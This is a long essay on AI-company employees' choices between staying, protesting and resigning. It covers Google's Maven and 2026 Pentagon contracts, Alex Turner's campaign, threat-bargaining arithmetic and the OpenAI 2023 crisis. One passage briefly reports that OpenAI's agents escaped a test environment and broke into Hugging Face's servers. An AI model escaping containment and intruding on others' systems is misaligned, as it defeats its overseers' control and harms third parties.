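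Anthropic has also given up revenue out of caution, at least for a time. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) praised the company for holding back its strongest model in April 2026, while it was competing fiercely with OpenAI. He thought this showed that chief executive Dario Amodei's strategy was working "so far", and expected investors and security officials to push to end the pause quickly. Companies rarely give up money without a reason, so this is better evidence than a statement of principles. But it shows what the leadership was willing to do, and is little evidence of whether an ordinary employee could have changed the decision.

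### Why critics expect insiders to fail

Critics who tell engineers never to work at a frontier AI company doubt that a recruit who hopes to warn the public about a dangerous model will have enough access to do so. They expect companies to keep sensitive information for senior staff, especially as the fear of leaks grows, so a recruit will probably know less than worried employees who are already there. An employee can also usually blow the whistle only once, because managers can move a known whistleblower away from secret research even if the law forbids dismissal. If the danger builds up gradually, the employee may keep waiting for clearer evidence until it is too late.

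The best reply is that junior employees become senior by staying, and that they need less access to decision-makers to influence work they do themselves. Someone who helps write Claude's instructions, for example, can influence them without attending a board meeting. But promotion takes time, and a company may promote the employees who have challenged it least.

Other critics argue that one more careful employee has no influence on a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. They point to OpenAI, where many safety-focused staff left. If these critics are right, a mass departure would not by itself make the companies behave better or worse, because the safety staff had never restrained them. The benefit would come from what the former employees did next, such as speaking freely and campaigning for regulation.

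Defenders of staying can argue that a company's decisions depend on what the people in it believe, and that even campaigners gain knowledge and credibility from having worked there. The value of that experience is a reason to work there for a while, but not necessarily to stay long, and it also supports leaving while one's knowledge is still current.

The most personal criticism is that AI companies corrupt the people who join them. Salaries, prestige and friendships make it easier to believe that the company is doing good. People also tend to overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. A new employee is one person among a thousand colleagues, and is unlikely to influence them more than they influence him or her. Many keep quiet about the dangers even before they are hired, because they want to remain employable.

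People who join an AI company won't necessarily lose their judgement. People who work for governments or campaign groups also face pressure to agree with their colleagues, and someone with published views and friends outside the company has some protection. Nobody seems to have measured how far employees' opinions about AI risk change after they join, which would be the most useful evidence. A change of opinion wouldn't prove corruption, since some people change their minds because they have learned something.

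Critics also worry that safety work helps companies build more powerful models. Researchers developed a way to train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make AI do what people wanted, but the method also made chatbots much easier to sell. A company can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for making its next model more capable, and it can point to its safety team when someone asks whether it should be building the model at all.

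Defenders reply that a company can't use safety research, even from outside, unless it has people who understand alignment. Some add that, with humanity's survival at stake, even raising the chance that a company builds superintelligence safely from 20 to 20.01 per cent would be an extraordinary achievement for one researcher.

But anyone who counts effects that small in favour of joining must also count equally small harms. Suppose the researcher's work also makes superintelligence arrive a few days sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. If this lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 percentage points, it cancels the whole benefit. Nobody can estimate either number well enough to say which is larger. The case for direct work is therefore strongest where the work does little to make models more capable or more profitable, as with research that shows how a safety method fails.

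### The licensed dissenter

An organisation can also defeat its critics by making them comfortable. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described how this happened in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). He wanted to explain why officials who doubted the war had so little effect on it.

Thomson called the process "the domestication of dissenters". George Ball, the under-secretary of state, opposed escalating the Vietnam War, and his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had heard the other side. Meanwhile, the war continued to grow. President Johnson reportedly used to greet another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own superior called him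 a favourite dove, and Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed feeling accepted.

Hirschman discussed this account in his 1970 book and added a reason why such dissent is weak. Once colleagues know that a person will object, they can discount the objection before they hear it. A safety researcher who opposes every release could likewise keep speaking at meetings without affecting the decisions.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials kept quiet on one issue so that people would listen to them on the next. They didn't resign because that would end whatever influence they had. Even very senior men with secure reputations stayed silent to keep their connection with power.

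Ball's conduct fits this description in part. According to The American Conservative's *Quitting Time?* (2026), he waited several months at the crucial stage in 1964 and 1965 before sending Johnson a blunt memo that called the war unwinnable. Near the end of his life, he explained that he had not resigned in protest because he believed that at the first hint of it, the White House would have leaked that he was incompetent and about to lose his job. That fear was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why he delayed the memo.

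The government also used its doubters to calm the war's critics, which they did well because they understood the critics. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, a doubter who had dealt with the region since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

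An AI company could use its most worried employees in much the same way, to reassure journalists, officials and nervous recruits. But Thomson and Ball could mostly only give advice, so they achieved little when Johnson ignored it, whereas a safety researcher whom managers ignore may still produce a method that makes the product safer. Thomson also accepted that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier, though no one can check that.

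Some officials who resigned have since recommended staying. In The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017), people who had left the American government over its Bosnia policy generally advised officials who opposed the new Trump administration to stay as long as possible. One of them, George Kenney, thought nobody would listen to those who left. But he was recommending obstruction, or throwing "sand in the gears", which doesn't require anyone in charge to listen. Civil servants with job protection can do this for longer than most company employees, whose managers can simply dismiss them.

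### Tests to set in advance

A person who stays to influence decisions needs some way to tell whether they are doing so. Working in the industry may change their judgement, so it helps to choose the tests before starting the job and give a copy to a friend outside the industry. The table lists possible tests that an employee could check once a year.

| What to check | Sign of influence | Sign of self-deception |
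|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The company took a costly step that the employee had predicted it would not take | The employee's successes were all things managers already planned |
| Access | The employee sees risk assessments before a release and can question the people who decide | The employee learns of decisions when it is too late to object |
| Time | Most of the employee's work affects the product or the company's rules | Most of it goes into reassuring outsiders |
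| Speech | The employee disagrees openly about as often as before | The employee keeps saving criticism for a more important occasion |
| Direct work | The company or its competitors use the employee's safety measures | Managers mainly cite the work as a reason to release models sooner |

The check on decisions works only if the employee writes down predictions beforehand. Suppose an employee makes 12 proposals in a year and the company adopts 9. Before making them, the employee gave 8 of the proposals a 90 per cent chance of happening anyway and the other 4 a 20 per cent chance. By those estimates, the expected number without the employee was 8 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2 = 8. The employee's apparent influence is one decision, and even that could be luck, though it may still be worth the year's work if the decision was important.

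An employee can also name events that would make them resign. Carlsmith's condition about his writing is easy to apply because he can tell whether he is still publishing what he wants to. His broader promise to leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake is harder to apply, since the job might affect his conclusion. Karnofsky has declined to name a level of AI capability at which he would stop. He would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act. This approach may be sensible for someone running a company, but an employee who used it could easily keep putting off leaving.

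Hirschman observed that when an organisation's conduct gets worse, its uneasy members may put off leaving because they feel even more strongly that they have to stay to prevent something worse still. An employee can guard against this by writing down in advance which events would make them leave, such as the company releasing a model over its safety team's objections or dropping a written commitment that the employee had relied on. If one of these happens, the employee can plan to stay only if a friend outside the company agrees that there is a good reason to.

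Yearly checks of influence are unfair to someone who stays in order to act in a rare emergency, because that person may have no visible influence for years and still be valuable. They need to decide in advance what evidence would make them speak and whom they would tell. They also need to decide whether their job would let them see that evidence, because if it wouldn't, waiting for the emergency is not a reason to stay.

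## Google and military AI, 2018 to 2026: employee protest tested twice

Google's employees have twice tried to stop the company from supplying AI to the Pentagon. Google let one contract lapse after thousands of them objected in 2018, but it signed a new agreement in 2026 despite objections from hundreds. Because the demands were similar and the company was the same, the two attempts offer an unusual chance to examine when employees can change what their employer does.

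### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to footage from its 1,100 drones. It wanted software that could identify objects and people, partly to improve the targeting of strikes against the Islamic State. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google won a contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal it by working through another company. Executives played down the contract as a $9 million deal, but Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

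Many employees first heard of the contract in late February 2018, and the press revealed it in March. Nearly 4,000 signed a petition asking Google to cancel it immediately and adopt a policy against military work. Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review and would save lives. It also said it was supplying open-source software, which the Pentagon could have used without Google's help. Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, defended the project to staff and hosted debates with speakers on both sides.

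In May about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some who left said executives had become less open about controversial projects and less interested in objections. One was no longer satisfied with raising concerns internally and thought leaving was the strongest statement available. The protest seemed to have failed at that point, since Google was still defending Maven and a leading contender for a far larger Pentagon contract.

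On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in March 2019. SiliconANGLE (2018) attributed the decision to employees' opposition and departures. That is plausible, because Google had expected the work to be lucrative and had defended it only weeks before. But hundreds of academics had also written in protest, and the company had faced months of public criticism. Nobody can say how much the resignations added to the petition's effect. Google could easily do without a dozen engineers, so if their resignations mattered, it was probably because they attracted attention or made managers fear that more would follow.

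The employees got less than they had asked for. Their protest changed Google's decision, but the company kept working on Maven for another nine months. The Pentagon then continued the project, which used AI to analyse drone footage, with other suppliers, including Palantir.

### A ban on weapons, and its removal

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including technology whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, Castelino (2018) thought it unclear whether the principles would prevent another project like Maven. They might not cover software that finds objects in drone footage, which can help someone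 aim a weapon but is not itself a weapon.

The principles did seem to influence a much bigger decision that October, when Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said the work might conflict with its values, Nix (2018) reported in *Google won't bid on $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal*. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

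The ban on weapons lasted until 4 February 2025. In Google's post *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles without the list of banned uses. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that companies in democracies should help support national security. Google would now assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and would stay consistent with international law and human rights. A Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025).

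Hassabis denied that this was a retreat. He told Perrigo (2025), in the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required Google to weigh benefits against harms. The 2018 principles did apply that test to technologies that might cause harm in general, but they separately ruled out weapons, whatever the benefits. The revision kept the test but removed the ban on weapons. Perrigo also reminded him that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis had obtained a pledge that the military would never use its technology. By the time of the interview, Google was selling that technology to the American and Israeli armed forces.

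### Turner's plan

The most detailed account of the 2026 protest is Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Alex Turner was a research scientist there, and he is openly angry with several of the people he describes. He describes private conversations only briefly and tells readers to take into account that they can't check what he says about them. News reports support his account of the main public events but contain little about what executives said to one another.

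Turner began his effort in January 2026, after federal officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti during an immigration crackdown. He learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the Department of Homeland Security and wanted the company to stop. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he assumed that its executives had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and strikes.

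He doubted that Google would care even if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. In his view, AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he might need only ten of them, or even one.

Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the team behind Gemini, its main AI model. Dean had publicly criticised immigration enforcement and, in 2018, had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Turner also saw a practical advantage in relying on one person. If several senior researchers threatened to resign together, Google could offer some of them retention bonuses of $15 million. Once a few accepted, the others would not know who was still serious, and each might decide that leaving alone was pointless.

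Dean suggested that Turner write to Hassabis, to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and to the head of its cloud business. Turner wrote to all three, but none replied. Dean agreed to meet him for lunch a few weeks later.

By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful" uses of their models and had threatened Anthropic for refusing. Turner feared that Google would give in, so he began trying to stop a military deal. He argued against one in an internal discussion channel, where a message got heart reactions from more than 125 colleagues. He then privately asked people who had reacted to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 employees signed in a day or two. The Maven petition was meant to impress management with numbers, but Turner mainly wanted Dean to know that colleagues would support him if he took a stand.

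Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris, he asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, to speak out and get the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to do the same. Russell told the audience that the association would probably poll its members about a statement supporting Anthropic. According to Turner, the poll never happened and neither Russell nor the association issued a statement.

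### From the court brief to the contract

In March Dean publicly supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the government by signing a legal brief with more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Turner says he asked Dean to sign and was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind.

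The *New York Times*, quoted by Turner, reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after protests. A former official said the brief had added to their concern, and that some in the administration feared Google might agree to a deal and then back out again. If this is right, the 2018 protest still affected Google's relations with the Pentagon eight years later. But Google signed less than six weeks after the report, so the officials' doubts at most delayed the deal.

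Turner expected Pichai to meet any objection with vague promises, so he wanted Dean to have something precise to ask for. He took holiday to write a 25-page proposal with two main limits:

- People would have to keep appropriate control over each use of force that involved Google's AI, with an exception for defences against incoming missiles and other munitions.
- The government could not use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of individuals who were not already under investigation.

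A seven-member body appointed by the chief scientist would review military contracts. Management could overrule it, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Turner included some less important provisions so that Google's negotiators would have something to remove.

Turner took the proposal to his lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not said what else they discussed. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to members of their teams, who liked the proposal but expected a response to take months, and Turner never received one. He says senior managers kept assuring him during this time that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

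On Monday 27 April, employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reported more than 560 signatures, and Turner reported more than 600. Turner also signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong demand. Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter had very little chance of changing the result because the negotiations were so close to completion.

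The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. These networks handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, according to The Jerusalem Post. The contract says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google can't veto lawful operations, and it has to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

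Lawyers and researchers who commented on the deal thought these limits were weak. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. He added that less of OpenAI's contract was public, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

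Google said it had amended an existing contract. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in an article UAS Vision reprinted as *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, that giving the Pentagon access to its ordinary models, without building special ones, was a responsible way to support national security. The company also said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google's leaders may sincerely hold that view, but under the reported terms they cannot enforce it.

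Turner resigned. He thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed the deal. He knew of only one other person who left over it, a director of security for Android. In August, Dean left with three colleagues to found a company. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected Dean's departure with the Pentagon.

Dean's departure supports Turner's premise that Google badly wanted to keep the group, since Pichai reportedly held several meetings to persuade them to stay. But there is no public evidence that Dean threatened to resign over the deal, and without a threat the plan was never really tried. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean made no threat. That assumes a threat would have won such limits, which is what needed to be shown.

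### Hassabis's seat at the table

Hassabis has argued for staying close to the people in charge. He once tried to secure a separate legal structure for DeepMind under a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis that Turner quotes, he said that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He also thought that people who write firm rules years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He chose to earn the trust of Google's leaders by working with them, so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up.

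Hassabis had separate reasons for accepting military work. He told Axios that capable models were now widely available and that "Western democratic values are under threat" (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He thought Google had a duty to help where it was especially capable, such as defending against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them.

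Turner replied that an executive with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but has shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company, and decides with less transparency. He also noted that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after failing to get a more independent structure. His main point was that Hassabis had a say throughout the negotiations, and the contract still contained no binding limit on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner granted that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, but thought the terms were already close to the worst he could imagine.

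The contract is strong evidence that Hassabis's senior position did not produce what the protesters wanted. It is weaker evidence that he lacked influence, because nobody outside the company knows whether he opposed the deal. His public statements suggest that he may have supported it. If so, the problem was his lack of independence from Google. Hassabis had signed the same pledge as Dean in 2018, but in 2025 he announced the end of Google's ban on weapons. He may have changed his mind because the world had become more dangerous, as he says, or because he had spent a decade inside Google, and his public statements fit both explanations.

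Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon contest in February 2026 gives some support to people who trust the company's internal processes. The $100 million contest was to develop drone swarms that commanders could control by voice, and Google withdrew on 11 February after its proposal was among those selected. According to an article that UAS Vision reprinted, the official explanation was a lack of "resourcing", but internal records showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Some of the employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed, so not all of Google's staff were on the protesters' side.

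Turner wrote his petition about two weeks after this withdrawal, so the petition can't have caused it. He accepted that Google's ethics review could sometimes stop a project, but doubted that it could do so under the classified deal. Reviewers could see that a drone swarm might become a weapon, but if the Pentagon uses Gemini to help choose a target on a classified network, they will probably never know. The contest continued without Google, with OpenAI, Palantir and xAI among the companies chosen to compete.

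### Why the second protest failed

The 2026 protest was smaller. A Google DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the letter eventually had about 1,000 signatures, compared with nearly 4,000 for the Maven petition. Turner knew of only two resignations, including his own. Management may have conceded less because fewer people objected, but that doesn't explain why so few did.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave the reporter two explanations. She said layoffs, and companies' hopes of replacing engineers with AI, had weakened workers' bargaining power. She also said Google had prepared for the next protest by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. The DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues didn't know about the deal or the letter, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating.

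The number of signatures can't distinguish between these explanations, since neither frightened nor uninformed employees would have signed. A survey of people who didn't sign could help. But the weak labour market is a poor explanation for the most senior researchers' caution, because Google was still trying hard to keep them and they could easily have found work elsewhere.

Timing also favoured management in 2026. The Maven protesters opposed a public contract that would soon need renewal, so Google could satisfy them by letting it expire. They had three months to build pressure before Greene's announcement. In 2026 Google negotiated in private, and the largest protest came on the day it signed. Turner had started his campaign two months earlier, but it depended on executives who mostly didn't respond.

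The government had also become more threatening. In 2018 Google could turn down the Pentagon without any obvious punishment, but in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing similar terms and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Google had more reason to fear losing other government business or facing other retaliation. Revenue from the new agreement probably doesn't explain the different outcome, since the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, while Google had hoped to earn $250 million a year from Maven.

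But fear of being treated like Anthropic can't explain why Google dropped its ban on weapons a year earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, speculated that Google already worried about being "ill-treated" by the new Trump administration, though he said he had no inside information. Google's leaders may also have come to want military work for the reasons they gave. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company could resist the pressure, though Anthropic suffered for it.

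OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply the Pentagon, which let Google argue that refusing would achieve little. Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of suppliers, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Competition alone doesn't explain the different outcome, because there were willing competitors in 2018 too, and Google still gave up Maven and the $10 billion cloud contract. Competition may have mattered more when combined with the government's threats, because the Pentagon can punish one supplier more easily when others will take its place. Turner thought Google could have joined Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI in resisting if it had shown more independence earlier.

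The drone contest is the most useful comparison because Google withdrew from it ten weeks before signing the classified deal, under the same government, with the same rivals and in the same labour market. These conditions did not force Google to accept every military project. But the contest was voluntary, and it was much more obviously about weapons than general access to Gemini was. Either difference may have made the contest easier to refuse, and only Google's internal records could show which mattered more.

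## Threatening to leave and refusing the work: organised pressure by employees

As far as outsiders know, no large group of Google's researchers told the company in 2026 that they would leave if it signed the Pentagon agreement. Turner had doubted that a coalition of senior people would hold together, so he relied on one man. The Google case therefore can't show what happens when hundreds of valuable employees threaten to leave at the same time. OpenAI's staff made such a threat in November 2023 and got most of what they wanted within two days.

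### Why a threat can do more than a resignation

Suppose a company has a contract worth $200 million, and the employees who object to it are worth $1 billion to the company. They say they will all leave unless it drops the contract. If managers think there is a probability p that the employees mean it, keeping the contract carries an expected loss of p × $1 billion, while dropping it costs $200 million. Managers who care only about money will drop it if

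p × 1,000 > 200, or p > 0.2.

So the managers have reason to give way if they think the chance of losing these employees is above 20 per cent. If they do give way, the employees stay in their jobs. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out much of the theory of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), stressed that a threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out.

If the employees simply resign, the company loses $1 billion whether or not it keeps the contract. The contract is still worth $200 million, so the company has no financial reason to drop it unless the leavers offer to come back or others might follow them.

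A few resignations can matter if managers fear that others will follow. Suppose 100 employees object to a contract, each is worth $10 million to the company, and managers see a 10 per cent chance that all of them will leave. The expected loss is $100 million, which is less than the contract is worth, so managers keep it. Then ten of the employees resign. If managers now see a 30 per cent chance of losing the other 90, the expected further loss is 0.3 × $900 million = $270 million. If that is more than the contract is worth, dropping it becomes the cheaper choice.

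Managers can also resist. If they see a 40 per cent chance of losing everyone, but $50 million in retention bonuses would reduce it to 10 per cent, they can pay the bonuses and keep the contract. The expected cost is then $150 million, made up of the bonuses and a $100 million expected loss from the remaining risk. Managers may also worry that giving in will encourage more demands. If they expect those demands to cost another $150 million, the chance of losing everyone has to exceed 35 per cent before they concede. This worry gives companies a reason to deny that pressure influenced them, which makes its effects harder to detect.

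Managers are more likely to believe a threat to leave if the employees have somewhere else to go and would lose little by leaving. A public threat is also more believable, because backing down would embarrass the employees. The demand should be something both sides can check, such as cancelling a named contract by a certain date. If employees only demand that the company take safety more seriously, managers can set up a committee and say they have done it. Managers must also believe that the employees will stay if they get their way, because the company gains very little by conceding to people who plan to leave anyway.

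### Why people wait for one another

Most employees can't threaten a $1 billion loss alone. They need numbers, but few people want to be the first to sign.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained the difficulty in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He supposed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign a public threat to resign, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs first, without waiting for anyone. That signature is enough for the person with threshold 1, the two signatures together are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

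If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still sign, but nobody would be willing to be the second, so the petition would stop at one signature. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A manager would see a revolt in one company and a lone dissenter in the other, though the two workforces feel almost the same. A short list of names is therefore weak evidence that few people object, which is one reason not to read too much into the smaller number of signatures at Google in 2026.

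People may also hide their opinions, which the economist Timur Kuran called "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). If most critics keep quiet because speaking is risky, each underestimates how many others there are. Opposition can then grow suddenly once a few people speak. Kuran applied the idea to the East German revolution of 1989, which Hirschman had explained through exit and voice. When pollsters later asked East Germans whether they had expected the revolution a year earlier, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

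Organisers can partly solve this problem with conditional pledges. Each employee privately tells the organiser how many others would have to join before they would sign, and the organiser publishes the names only if there are enough. In the company where the petition stopped at one signature, all 100 pledges could take effect together, because each employee would be signing with 99 others. This works only if employees trust the organiser not to leak the list.

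In Granovetter's simplest example, every signature counts equally, but a famous researcher's name will probably persuade more people than a new graduate's. Some employees who would otherwise sign will wait if their company keeps them from seeing who else objects, or if managers punish the first people to speak.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had quit in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a public letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed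 him left the board.

This threat had almost everything that makes a threat credible. The demand was precise, nearly all the staff would have left, and the signers said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for them all. It may still have been partly a bluff, since Business Insider later reported that employees had not really wanted to work at Microsoft. But the board could hardly ignore the chance of a mass departure.

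Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter doesn't deserve all the credit. The 700 people who signed it may not all have thought the board was wrong. Many employees stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, which the company's collapse would have ruined. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that staff had believed the company would fall apart without Altman and that some were afraid to oppose him. If so, Kuran's point applies to the signers too, because people can also hide their doubts by joining a protest.

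OpenAI's board was supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit, and critics of the AI industry had hoped it would restrain the company. Employees used the threat of leaving to overturn the board's most drastic attempt to control the company. Such threats can therefore serve any aim that valuable employees share, including keeping a company on the course its critics fear. According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Directors who believed that would have had little reason to give in.

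### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The protests at Microsoft in 2025 involved fewer people and no threat of mass departure. A group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, wanted the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. In April, Microsoft dismissed two employees who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event. In May, the company said its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August, protesters occupied part of the campus and the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, and Microsoft then dismissed four more employees.

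Microsoft partly changed course. On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft ordered an outside review nine days later. On 25 September, Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. The company's other work for the Israeli military continued.

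The timing suggests that the Guardian's report did more than the protests. Microsoft had kept the contracts through months of disruption, then acted within seven weeks of the report, which gave evidence that a customer had broken Microsoft's rules against mass surveillance of civilians. Smith also credited the newspaper. But the protesters may have made the company more willing to act, and the journalists relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents, so insiders also contributed in a less visible way. The effect on surveillance may have been small, because the Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

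### "Pacing the Frontier" and OpenAI's politics

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company where developers share AI models. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up.

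When employees at a single company threaten to leave, its managers can refuse to slow down because doing so alone could lose them ground to rivals. A letter signed across the industry weakens that excuse a little, since the rivals' employees are asking for the same thing. But the signers do not seem to have said that they would resign or stop work if the companies ignored them. In the bargaining example, such a letter influences managers only if they suspect that some signers might leave, or if it attracts the attention of people with more power.

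Some of what the signers wanted then happened. Several AI executives joined the calls for slower development, and on 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access, as Anthropic had already done. By late October, OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a group of members of Congress. But the hack would have put pressure on the company even without the letter, and later security incidents added to that pressure. The letter probably made it easier for others to speak out. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, several colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his concerns.

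The best evidence of continuing influence is in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article on researchers who openly challenge their employers. It reports that Brockman scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

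An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that the company had a lot of healthy internal debate but ultimately based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology and how fast that technology was advancing. People close to the companies added that executives had adapted to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Once some regulation seemed inevitable, companies had good reason to support bills they could influence.

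The employees' account is most plausible for the donation, because researchers had criticised that particular group. Even so, the main evidence is the timing, and Brockman may have had other reasons. The change of position on the bills is harder to attribute to staff, since the hack and the backlash had made it harder for any AI company to oppose them. It would help to know whether companies with quieter employees changed their positions at the same time.

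Researchers don't always have to threaten to leave to influence their employers. Curi reported that competition for the best researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor said chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. If executives believe this, they will consider the risk of departures before anyone mentions leaving. But this power belongs mostly to a small elite, and not everyone in government welcomes it. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

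### Refusing the work and staying

Coxon's resignation started an argument among people worried about AI over whether employees should stay and openly refuse harmful work instead of quitting.

Supporters of open refusal think it puts more pressure on the employer than resigning does. If managers dismiss a respected researcher for saying a project is wrong, colleagues may lose trust in management, and the press has a better story than an ordinary resignation. Managers might therefore prefer to negotiate. In the meantime, the researcher still holds the post, so the company hasn't replaced them with someone who has fewer scruples.

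The main reply is that the company can give the researcher a harmless job with little influence instead of dismissing them, then wait for a mistake that would justify firing them. A rich company can afford to do this for years. Colleagues can also take over the refused task, so the replaceability problem applies within a team too. If nine other people on the team can do the work, one refusal may delay it by only a few days.

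The two sides also disagree about whether resigning or refusing sends a clearer message. Anyone can verify a resignation, but refusal usually happens in private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether someone who still draws a large salary has stopped doing harmful work or has found a comfortable excuse to stay. A person who resigns can also choose the moment and prepare a public explanation, whereas a refuser may have to leave at a time that suits the company.

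On the other hand, someone who refuses to train a particular model shows managers exactly what they would have to change, while a resignation may suggest that no change would be enough. Continuing to refuse under pressure is also a sign of sincerity. But safety researchers may find it difficult to refuse specific tasks, because their employers seldom ask them to do anything plainly harmful. If they object to the company as a whole, they have to refuse all their work, and managers can then say with some justification that they dismissed someone for not doing the job.

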